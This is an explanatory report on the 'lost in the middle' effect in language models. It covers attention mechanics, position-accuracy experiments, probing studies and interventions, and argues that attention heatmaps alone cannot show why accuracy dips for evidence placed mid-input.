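# Position curves, attention heatmaps and what they show about how language models use their input

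## Attention weights, position curves and the claim that links them

Large language models often answer a question less accurately when the passage containing the answer is in the middle of a long input than when it is near the start or end. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave this pattern its usual name, "lost in the middle", in 2023. A position curve plots accuracy against the position of that passage, which this report calls the evidence (some papers say "gold document" or "needle"). The common explanation is that the model attends less to the middle. Researchers often support this with an attention heatmap, which uses colour to show how much weight the model's internal units give to each part of the input. Whether the explanation follows from the curve or the heatmap depends on what those weights are and how the rest of the network uses them.

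### One attention head

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates these vectors many times and uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. Nearly all large models build on the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. In a transformer, attention is the step that moves information from one token to another.

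The unit that does this is the attention head. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones, by multiplying it with three matrices that training has fixed. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain them as three roles of the same token. The query is the token as the current element, in search of a match. The key is the token as something for later queries to match. The value is what the token passes on when a match occurs. One line holds the whole computation:

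Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the query, key and value vectors of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. These scores grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from, so they divided by √d. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1.

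This example uses the three tokens "The vault opened", with d = 4 and a head whose query at "opened" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The numbers below are invented, and the last column is calculated from unrounded weights.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| vault | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 1) | (0.49, 0.24) |
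| opened | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, −1) | (0.09, −0.09) |

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weight on "The" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 0.67. The head's output at "opened" is the sum of the last column, (0.65, 0.15). "The" gets two thirds of the weight but supplies only about a tenth of the output's first number and none of the second, because its value vector is so short.

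In a real head, one more matrix, the output matrix, converts the result back to the length of the token's own vector. A token's contribution to the head's output is therefore its attention weight times its value vector, transformed by the output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the choice of which tokens a head reads from, which the weights determine, is separable from what the head carries over, which depends on the value and output matrices. A heatmap of the weights shows only which tokens the head reads from.

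Attention weights are also shares of a fixed total. In an input of 100,000 tokens, the average weight is 1/100,000 of that total, so a head that weighted every token equally would give a 100-token evidence passage a thousandth of it. Saying that a passage gets "little attention" is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another passage of the same length.

### Heads, layers and the order of tokens

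A layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights, so no model has a single attention pattern that a picture could show. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in each of its two halves. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists 32 layers of 32 heads for the small Llama-3.1 8B (1,024 heads in total) and 61 layers of 128 heads for DeepSeek-V3 (7,808 in total). Each head produces a grid of weights with one row and one column per token, so a single grid for an input of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion entries.

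After the heads, each layer applies a small network to every token separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps carries the token's vector past the step unchanged and adds the step's output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, as Elhage and colleagues describe it. This makes a weight in a high layer harder to interpret, because the vector at the position it goes to also holds information from other tokens by then. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) made the same point about an older kind of network in *Staying True to Your Word*, arguing that the weight on a word is really a weight on that word in its context.

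Models that write text from left to right also have a causal mask, which lets a head at one token attend only to that token and earlier ones. The software sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them weights of exactly zero. In the example, "The" is the first token, so it can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever its query is. Every later token can attend to the first token of an input, but very few can attend to a token near the end.

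Within a single head, the formula does not depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so shuffling them would leave each one's weight unchanged. Designers therefore add a positional encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors. According to Roitman, the dominant method since 2022 has been rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score for a query and key then depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. Moving a passage can therefore change its weights even if its wording stays the same, which is one good reason to suspect attention when accuracy changes with position.

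The textbook description no longer fits every model. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on discarding unneeded input tokens, describes the small open model Qwen3.5-2B, which has attention of this kind in only every fourth of its 24 layers. The other 18 layers pass information along through a running summary of fixed size and have no attention weights to plot.

### From the curve to the weights

*Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) describes how researchers obtain a position curve. They insert one relevant fact at a chosen position, fill the rest of the input with distractors, and ask a question whose answer depends on that fact alone. They repeat this for many positions and inputs. The familiar result is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy higher near the start and end than in the middle.

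Some writers infer from lower accuracy in the middle of the input that the model attends less to the middle. Versions of this inference appear in textbooks, research papers and the press. Roitman calls the U-shaped curve "a direct consequence of attention dilution" in combination with the biases of positional encodings. Dilution is the fall in the average attention weight as the input grows. It cannot produce a U by itself because it reduces the weights at the start and end just as much, so in this explanation the U shape must come entirely from the positional biases. Later in the same book, Roitman advises readers to use attention pictures to generate hypotheses and not as faithful explanations.

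*CoMemo* (2025), a paper on models that take both images and text, is blunter and states as a finding that the way causal attention distributes its weights "is the cause of" the phenomenon. The plot it offers as evidence shows the average attention weight and average gradient (a measure of sensitivity) at each position in one model, but not accuracy.

Press coverage can make attention and accuracy seem like the same thing, though more subtly. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), which reports on theoretical work by Xinyi Wu and colleagues, opens with a lawyer whose assistant software is more likely to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit if it is on the first or last pages. The article then explains that the causal mask can make a transformer "pay more attention" to the beginning, and describes experiments in which retrieval accuracy was highest at the start, fell towards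 the middle and recovered slightly near the end.

Chowdhury (2026) writes in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the mechanistic cause "remains debated". Some researchers think the cause is a tendency, learned in training, to put spare attention weight on the first token; others think it is the way RoPE favours nearby tokens. Chowdhury argues that the cause lies in the architecture itself and is present before any training.

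### Four claims in one sentence

The inference runs together four claims, and any of the first three could hold without the others:

- Accuracy varies with the position of the evidence.
- Attention weights vary with position.
- The contribution of tokens varies with position.
- The variation in weights causes the variation in accuracy.

A claim about accuracy needs an experiment on the model's behaviour. The experimenter keeps the question, the evidence and the distractors the same, changes only the position of the evidence, and uses enough questions to distinguish a dip in accuracy from noise. Anyone who can send text to a model can run this experiment.

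Outsiders can get attention weights only for open models. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that search very large photographs, compares seven models but prints heatmaps only for the five open ones, because the attention of the proprietary ones is not available. Researchers also have to choose which heads and layers to count and which token to measure from. If the middle of an input holds only distractors, a well-functioning model should give it low weight. The useful comparison is therefore between the weights on the same evidence at different positions, usually summed over the evidence's tokens to give its attention mass. A related problem in images is that some parts attract high weights whatever the request. *ViRA* therefore divides the attention during the model's reply by the attention under a generic request to describe the image.

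Calculating contributions requires the value vectors and the output matrix, as in the last column of the table, and the result covers only a single head. An input token's influence is how much it affects the model's final output, after all the layers. Researchers estimate it with gradients or by removing the token.

Attention weights and influence can differ completely in how they vary with position, and the clearest example is a network with random, untrained parameters. Its queries and keys have no systematic relation, so each head in every layer spreads its weight roughly evenly over the tokens that the mask allows. Chowdhury measured influence on the last token in such a network, a 24-layer Qwen2 with an input of 2,048 tokens, and found a pronounced U-shaped curve. Because the network is untrained, it cannot answer a question about its input wherever the answer appears, and Chowdhury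 declines to treat this measure of influence as a measure of retrieval accuracy.

The causal claim needs the strongest evidence. If accuracy and the attention weights on the evidence both dip when the evidence is in the middle of the input, the low weights might be causing the drop in accuracy. But the early layers might also encode evidence in the middle poorly, so that later heads find no good match for their queries and the answer comes out wrong. Raising the weights would then only deliver more of a bad vector. Heatmaps look the same in both cases. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) argues that pictures of attention are observations and can show correlation, but a causal claim needs an intervention, which means changing something inside the model, leaving the rest alone, and recording how the output changes. The simplest version sets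 one head's output to zero. For the position curve, the corresponding test changes the weights on evidence in the middle and checks whether the dip in accuracy changes with them.

Interventions are easier to run than to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that later parts of a network can compensate for a missing head, and that if two heads do the same job, each will look dispensable until an experimenter removes both. Setting a head's output to zero may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average output instead.

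### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it convinces people, and its faithfulness, which is whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other.

Attention heatmaps have been plausible from the start. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, and noted heads whose behaviour seemed related to the grammar of the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin show a simplified picture for "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", in which "it" gives most weight to "chicken" and "road". They call this sensible because "it" could refer to either. Such a picture is plausible because it matches how a person would read the sentence. Treating it as an explanation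 requires the further assumption, spelled out by Tutek and Šnajder, that the weight on a word faithfully measures how important the word was to the model's decision.

Asking people whether they approve of a heatmap cannot test that assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the model's decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not.

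They also warn against treating explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers still rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and that the results can vary from one task or model to another.

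"The model attends less to the middle" is a very plausible explanation because people also skim the middle of long documents. If it is also faithful, it should predict how much accuracy recovers when an experimenter raises the attention weights on evidence in the middle, and in which models accuracy does not recover at all.

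## What an accuracy-by-position curve measures

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the text they gave to language models and scored the output. They offer a few hypotheses about what happens inside the models, but they didn't measure attention weights, so their curves are evidence only about accuracy.

### The 2023 experiments

The main task imitates a search assistant that receives a question and the documents a search engine has found. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that annotators had matched to an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. That paragraph was the evidence, and the distractors were the Wikipedia passages that a retrieval system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Each input held 10, 20 or 30 documents followed by the question, and only the evidence's position in the list changed. A reply counted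 as correct if it contained one of the annotated answers.

For comparison, the models also answered the questions with no documents (the closed-book baseline) and with the evidence alone. The table gives percentage accuracy with 20 documents. All four models are long out of date.

| Model | Evidence 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
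| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the famous dip of more than 20 points. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct lost between four and five points from their best position to their worst, and LongChat-13B's accuracy fell steeply after the first position and barely recovered. Even at its best position, MPT-30B-Instruct scored 25.6 points lower than it did with the evidence alone, so adding 19 other documents reduced its accuracy far more than changing the position of the evidence did.

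GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the evidence in tenth place than with no documents (closed-book). The prompt told it to use only the search results, and 19 of those were misleading, so it may also have given up answers it knew. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model never saw the passage. The other three models stayed well above their closed-book scores at every position, so they got a good deal out of evidence in the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a paper on shortening long inputs, argues on these grounds against deleting the middle to save space, since models may still be using text there even when it is hard to use.

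A second task uses almost no natural language. The input is a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every position, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle. LongChat-13B had trouble with pairs at the start of the 140-pair list because it tended to write code for looking up the answer instead of giving it, which an accuracy score can't show.

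### What else changes the shape

In both tasks the question came last, so the causal mask kept the models from using it while they processed the preceding text. When Nelson Liu and colleagues put the identifier both before and after the list of pairs, all the models retrieved values almost perfectly. With 300 pairs, the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 45.6% accuracy at its worst position to 100%. The models could evidently retrieve from the middle when the identifier also came before the list. The same change hardly affected the curve for document questions.

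A curve can also be flat because the test is too easy. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports such a case for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, it answered every question correctly at every position, so there was no visible position effect. From 8,000 tokens on, it was more accurate when the information it needed was near the end of the input.

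Answers learned in training also flatten the curve, because a model can give them wherever the evidence is. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, asked four models the questions from three public benchmarks without any documents. Llama 3.3 70B got 92.2% right on TriviaQA, 74.6% on Natural Questions, the collection behind the 2023 experiments, and 49.6% on PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects. The three smaller models answered far fewer PopQA questions correctly without documents, and the position of the evidence affected their accuracy more on that benchmark. Random identifiers avoid this problem, because no model can have memorised them.

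The surrounding text also affects the curve. With random Wikipedia documents as distractors, the 2023 models all scored higher, but their accuracy still dipped in the middle. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a less stable pattern in the small Pythia models. The models read filler text containing a statement that contradicted a fact they had memorised, then answered a question about that fact. When the filler was competing statements about capital cities, the models were typically least likely to follow the contradictory statement if it was in the middle. With ordinary prose as filler, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 92.5% of the time when it was at the start of a 128-token input and 40.7% of the time when it came immediately before the question.

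In some tests, content also varies with position. In the sentence task of *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models choose the sentence missing from a document, and most did best when the gap was in the middle. The paper's explanation is that opening and closing sentences resemble one another, while those in between contain concrete facts that tie them to their neighbours. In the word and paragraph tasks, accuracy showed the usual dip in the middle, and the paper infers that models "struggle to sustain effective attention over the full sequence". By that reasoning, the sentence results would show that attention is best in the middle. Both readings go beyond what accuracy scores can show.

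### How full the context window is

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because their inputs filled different shares of it. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input hid a short story at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and the models answered questions about it. One story, for example, states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha younger than Julie. The inputs filled between 6% and 100% of the window. The strength of the dip was defined as:

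(accuracy first − accuracy middle) + (accuracy last − accuracy middle)

The score is 0 if either difference is zero or negative, as happens when accuracy only rises or only falls across positions. With the tenth position as the middle, the figures in the table above give scores of 31.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.4 for Claude-1.3. LongChat-13B scores 0 despite its 13-point fall, because its accuracy in last place was 0.3 points below the middle.

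By this measure, the dip was strongest when the input filled up to half of the window. With longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or lower while accuracy at the end stayed high, so the U became a slope rising towards the end. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, also reports that accuracy on long inputs was often higher in the middle than at the start. For curves like these, comparing the two ends is more informative. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) defines the recency gap as recall near the question minus recall at the opening. The gap is usually positive, though the paper also reports a negative case.

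Veseli and colleagues paired every question that required reasoning with one that only asked for a fact stated in the input. When a model got the fact right, its accuracy on the reasoning question varied much less with position, and for some models the curve was almost flat. Most of the dip therefore seems to come from failures to retrieve the fact. How retrieval fails is still unclear, because it was tested only through the model's answers.

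The 50% threshold does not fit all the older data. In the 2023 experiments, twenty documents came to about 2,950 tokens, which is 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but only 18% of its 16K version's. The two models' curves still never differ by more than 0.3 points. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have offered much the same model under both names. The Llama-2 results are stronger evidence. Its window is 4,096 tokens, and the inputs so nearly filled it that the researchers had to discard 20 questions that overflowed. The 13B and 70B versions still produced a U-shaped curve, while the 7B version was most accurate when the answer was near the end. The threshold may hold only for some models, or for some kinds of test.

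Adding documents and moving the evidence are also separate changes, although long-input tests often make both at once. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the evidence first and increased the number of documents from 10 to 30, which hardly affected accuracy. Moving the evidence within a list of 20 documents had a larger effect. The position test used only 40 questions and one model, but the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had earlier shown roughly the same pattern. When the number of documents rose from 10 to 30, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the evidence first and by about ten with the evidence in the middle.

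### Models, languages and prompts

Even models of similar size can score best with the evidence at opposite ends of the input. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on 2,000 questions in each of five languages, placing the evidence first, in the middle or last among a handful of passages. Qwen mostly did best with the evidence last, and Llama with the evidence first. In English, position made little difference, and both models scored 93% or more everywhere. In Hindi, Llama's accuracy fell steadily from 72.9% with the evidence first to 67.6% in the middle and 64.4% last, while Qwen scored 61.9%, 60.9% and 64.3%. Which end gave the higher score depended mostly on the model, and the size of the difference depended on the language.

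The gap between positions also depended on the prompt. In one version of the experiment, every passage, including the evidence, carried a relevance score of zero, and the instructions told the model to decline if no passage was relevant enough. Llama's accuracy in Hindi fell to 30.9% with the evidence first and 3.8% with the evidence last. The gap more than tripled, from 8.5 to 27.1 points, although the passages had not changed. Much of the second curve shows how readily the model declined to answer when the evidence was mislabeled, but someone who saw only that curve might diagnose a severe inability to read the end of the input.

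### Search results and coding agents

Controlled tests include exactly one useful passage, but real search results may contain several or none. Cuconasu and colleagues tested both situations. With one useful passage among five, Qwen 2.5 7B's scores formed a shallow U-shaped curve, ranging from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the passage's position. They then gave four models the top five or ten passages from real retrieval systems in various orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model was known to do best. With five passages, no order differed significantly from random shuffling. With ten, there was one significant difference, in one retrieval system.

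Their explanation is that a good search engine also ranks misleading passages highly. More than 60% of the questions had at least one strongly misleading passage among the top ten, and a favourable position increases the influence of such passages just as it does for useful ones. When Qwen had only misleading or irrelevant passages and should have declined to answer, its probability of answering was 36–44% if the most misleading passage was at either end and 28–34% if it was in between. So position still affects how the model uses each passage, but the effects roughly cancel out on average. The inputs were also short, with ten passages of about 256 tokens each, so the result is weak evidence about very long documents.

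Position may not affect instructions the way it affects facts. Coding agents read a configuration file at the start of a session and should follow its rules throughout. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule that every new or modified function must begin with a certain comment, placing it at five positions in a 250-line file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% of functions, from the top position to the bottom. A test for a U shape found no sign of one (p = 0.94).

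That is weaker than evidence that position makes no difference. The experiment could rule out effects above about six points but not smaller ones, so it could have missed a dip as large as Claude-1.3's in the table above. McMillan also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gave positive support for file length having no effect but none for position having no effect. The file held only two to three thousand tokens, and the agent reads it before starting work, so all five positions were probably close to the beginning of the full input. The end of the input may also contain nothing that helps the model find a standing rule, since such a rule doesn't answer a question.

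### Where the dip persists in 2026

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test in October 2026 with eight models in four languages. In English, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points between its best and worst positions. The other seven, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had gaps of 2.1 to 3.5 points. With 500 questions per language, 2.1 points is about ten questions. Chance alone would produce some gap, because the best score minus the worst can never be negative. But most of the curves were U-shaped, so a small real effect probably remains.

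Gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 9.8 points in Spanish for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.2 in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. The two DeepSeek models had flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering. To see why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. Weighing documents against each other seems to be at least as big a problem as finding them.

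Better models probably explain only part of the improvement since 2023. Li and colleagues used random documents as distractors, which are easier to rule out than the close matches in the original experiments. Position also still matters in other tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which of the four letters marked the correct option.

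Small and older open models still show a clear dip. *Make Position Uninformative* (November 2026), a paper on removing the effect by further training, reports that Vicuna-7B's accuracy falls from 62.8% to 51.3% when the answer moves from the first of 20 documents to the fifteenth.

These results don't show what happens in very long inputs. *The Position Curse* (2026) lists context windows of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 and a million for Claude Opus 4.7. Twenty documents of the size used in 2023, about 3,000 tokens in total, would fill about 0.3% of either window. If the shape of the curve changes as the window fills, a nearly flat curve at 3,000 tokens is a poor predictor of the same model's curve at 500,000.

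### Why outsiders often have only the curve

Researchers accessed GPT-5.2 through the provider's API, which accepts text and returns text, as they had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3. That is enough to plot a position curve, but providers of closed models do not release the attention weights, so outsiders cannot read or change them.

Measuring an accuracy-by-position curve can be expensive. Nelson Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 500 document questions because running all their experiments on it would have cost more than $6,000. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $10,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

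An outsider who explains a closed model's dip by its attention is therefore relying on attention data from an open model, or on no attention data at all. Applying one model's data to another is risky even when the two are about the same size, as the opposite preferences of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B show. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the remaining two points for GPT-5.2 are related to attention.

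## Why the same curve can come from different mechanisms

A model can answer wrongly because it failed to find the evidence, or because it found the evidence and then failed to use it. If a correct answer requires both steps, accuracy at any position is a product:

accuracy = chance of finding the evidence × chance of using it once found

The two models in this table are invented. Model A misses evidence in the middle more often but always uses what it finds. Model B finds evidence equally well everywhere but uses it less reliably when it comes from the middle.

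| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, finding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model A, using | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Model A, accuracy** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model B, finding | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B, using | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| **Model B, accuracy** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The position curves are identical, and asking more questions would only measure the same three accuracies more precisely. Many other pairs of rates would also fit, since the finding rate in the middle could be anything from 0.6 to 1 as long as it and the rate of use multiply to 0.6.

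The difference affects which repair would work. Raising the rate at which Model A finds evidence in the middle to 0.9 would raise its accuracy there to 0.9. Model B already finds the evidence that often, so the same repair would leave its accuracy there at 0.6.

Real models can also answer from memory when they miss the evidence, which adds a third unknown:

accuracy = finding × using + (1 − finding) × answering from memory

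If a model always uses what it finds and answers half of the remaining questions correctly from memory (a little less than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 56% without documents), finding rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 give the same curve again. A dip from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore fits a finding rate that drops to 0.2 in the middle, one that drops to 0.6, and one that doesn't drop at all.

### Finding the evidence without using it

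Real models do sometimes fail to use information they can retrieve. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As the inputs grew, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question, so distance from the question can't be the reason. The paper's remedy is to have the model recite the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

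That failure depends on the length of the input, not on the position of the evidence. Veseli and colleagues' results suggest that position effects come from failures of retrieval, but the researchers counted a fact as retrieved only if the model stated it in an answer. To state a fact, the model has to locate it in the input and then get it into the output, and either step could fail.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, tried to separate these steps by examining the model's internal vectors. They used the two tasks from the 2023 experiments, with 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 documents, and put the evidence at 11 positions. For every prompt, they recorded the last token's vector at each layer. They then trained a linear probe, a small classifier separate from the model, on each layer's vectors to predict which of the 11 positions held the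 evidence. Each task had 110,000 prompts, and they tested the probes on prompts not used in training.

With identifier pairs, the probe on at least one layer predicted the right pair's position almost perfectly, wherever the pair was, even when the model returned a wrong value or replied that the pair wasn't there. With documents, the best layer's probe was also more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell".

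Evidence in the middle also took more layers to become readable to the probes, and with documents the probe's accuracy then declined again in later layers. In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, positions that became readable later also tended to have lower answer accuracy. This correlation could mean that locating evidence late causes wrong answers, or that whatever makes evidence in the middle hard to locate also makes it hard to use.

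### What a probe proves

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector. A linear classifier could hardly compare one identifier with a hundred others using a single vector, so the network must have made the comparison and passed the result to the last token. Only attention moves information between tokens in these transformers, so some heads must have passed on information about where the evidence was, perhaps by way of the question's tokens. This counts against the crudest version of the usual explanation, in which the model never attends to the middle of its input.

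The probe result is much weaker evidence that the model had the answer and failed to give it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where a document is and citing from it are different abilities. The last token's vector could indicate that the matching pair is the fiftieth without containing the value the model should copy. The probe also had an easier task. It chose among 11 positions, so guessing would have been right 9% of the time, while the model had to write out a 128-bit identifier or a correct answer. Lu and colleagues also reported the probe's result from the best of many layers, but the model gets only one output.

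Information can also be present without the model using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a vector may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), networks learned an artificial task, and probes could recover a property of the input well above chance even when that property was random noise. Researchers usually guard against this by using a simple probe, on the theory that a linear classifier can detect only features that the model itself uses, while a more complex one might compute them itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, found that some of the assumptions behind probing are better supported than others.

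Probe results on wrong answers need particular care. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which a model had chosen the wrong value from several competing ones. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, which the paper describes as 37 times chance and as support for a "present but not used" account. Chance here means a guess among about 50 possible values. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for this kind of test, a guess among the values that appear in the input. Even that can be too lenient when all the trials are errors. If an input contained only two candidates, a probe could get a perfect score by selecting the one the model hadn't chosen.

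A model's output can hold more information than a right-or-wrong score captures. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with what could be read from the output. When models wrote free text, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible answer did at least as well as the probes. The paper then used a task about an ant moving on a grid, where the wording of a proposed answer gave no hint of whether it was right. On short paths the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output margin scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so the model held some information that its output did not show. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were close to chance. Lu and colleagues' test would be fairer if the model were also asked which document is relevant, and its probabilities for the 11 positions were compared with the probe's.

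A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which vectors were added to a model's internal activity to push it towards a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, this changed the output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to read the answer. So evidence in the middle of the input might still affect the answer even if a probe can't locate it, and showing that the model uses that evidence takes an intervention.

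### Training one architecture to produce different curves

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) created the curve by training models from random starting values. Their paper, *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, shares its main title with the 2023 study. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks borrowed from research on human memory.

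In free recall, the model has to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it has to reproduce only the last *n* items, where *n* is chosen at random from 1 to 7. It has to reproduce the final item in every trial, the seventh from the end in one trial out of seven, and earlier items in none.

Models trained only on free recall remembered almost everything. They tended to begin with the first item and work forwards, which psychologists count as a primacy effect, an advantage for the start of the list. Models trained on running span recalled items towards the end better, a recency effect. Training on both tasks together gave the two GPT-2 models a U-shaped curve in free recall. Llama still recalled nearly everything after this training, but it now began sometimes at the start of the list and sometimes at the end, a change that its accuracy curve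 alone would not have shown.

A second set of experiments was closer to ordinary language-model training. The model saw a list of symbols, then a short stretch of the same list followed by blanks to fill in. Mixing blanks drawn evenly from the whole list with blanks drawn mostly from its end again produced a U-shaped curve, which was clear in GPT-2 and slight in Llama.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang conclude that the dip is an adaptation to the demands of training, and not simply a loss of information. Their results do show that a mixture of demands is enough to produce it. The recency effect is unsurprising, because the training rewarded recall of the final items more often. How far this explains commercial models is uncertain, because the mixture of free recall and running span in ordinary text is unknown. Chowdhury also found a U-shaped curve of influence in an untrained network, so such a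 curve can arise without training.

### Disrupting one end of the U

The same researchers then asked what produced each end of the curve. They suspected attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive much attention but add little to the output. For each head, they averaged the attention weight from later tokens to the first token. They applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to every attention layer where that average exceeded 0.8.

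In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, and most for the first item. In running span, the change was small and not statistically significant. On the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve and their recall worsened throughout the list, while Llama's worsened only near the beginning. In GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention to another position lowered recall only for the item at that position and its neighbours.

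Because this experiment is an intervention, it is better evidence than a heatmap. It suggests that the two arms of the U depend on partly separate mechanisms, since damage that removed the advantage at the start left running span almost intact. But dropout on an entire layer disrupts everything its heads do, including any useful work unrelated to the sinks. Applying the same dropout to layers without sinks would help to separate the effect of disrupting the sinks from the effect of disrupting other work. The size of the effect also varied between models. In the fill-in task with evenly drawn blanks, the disruption significantly reduced recall in both GPT-2 models but not in Llama.

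### The same recall with and without attention

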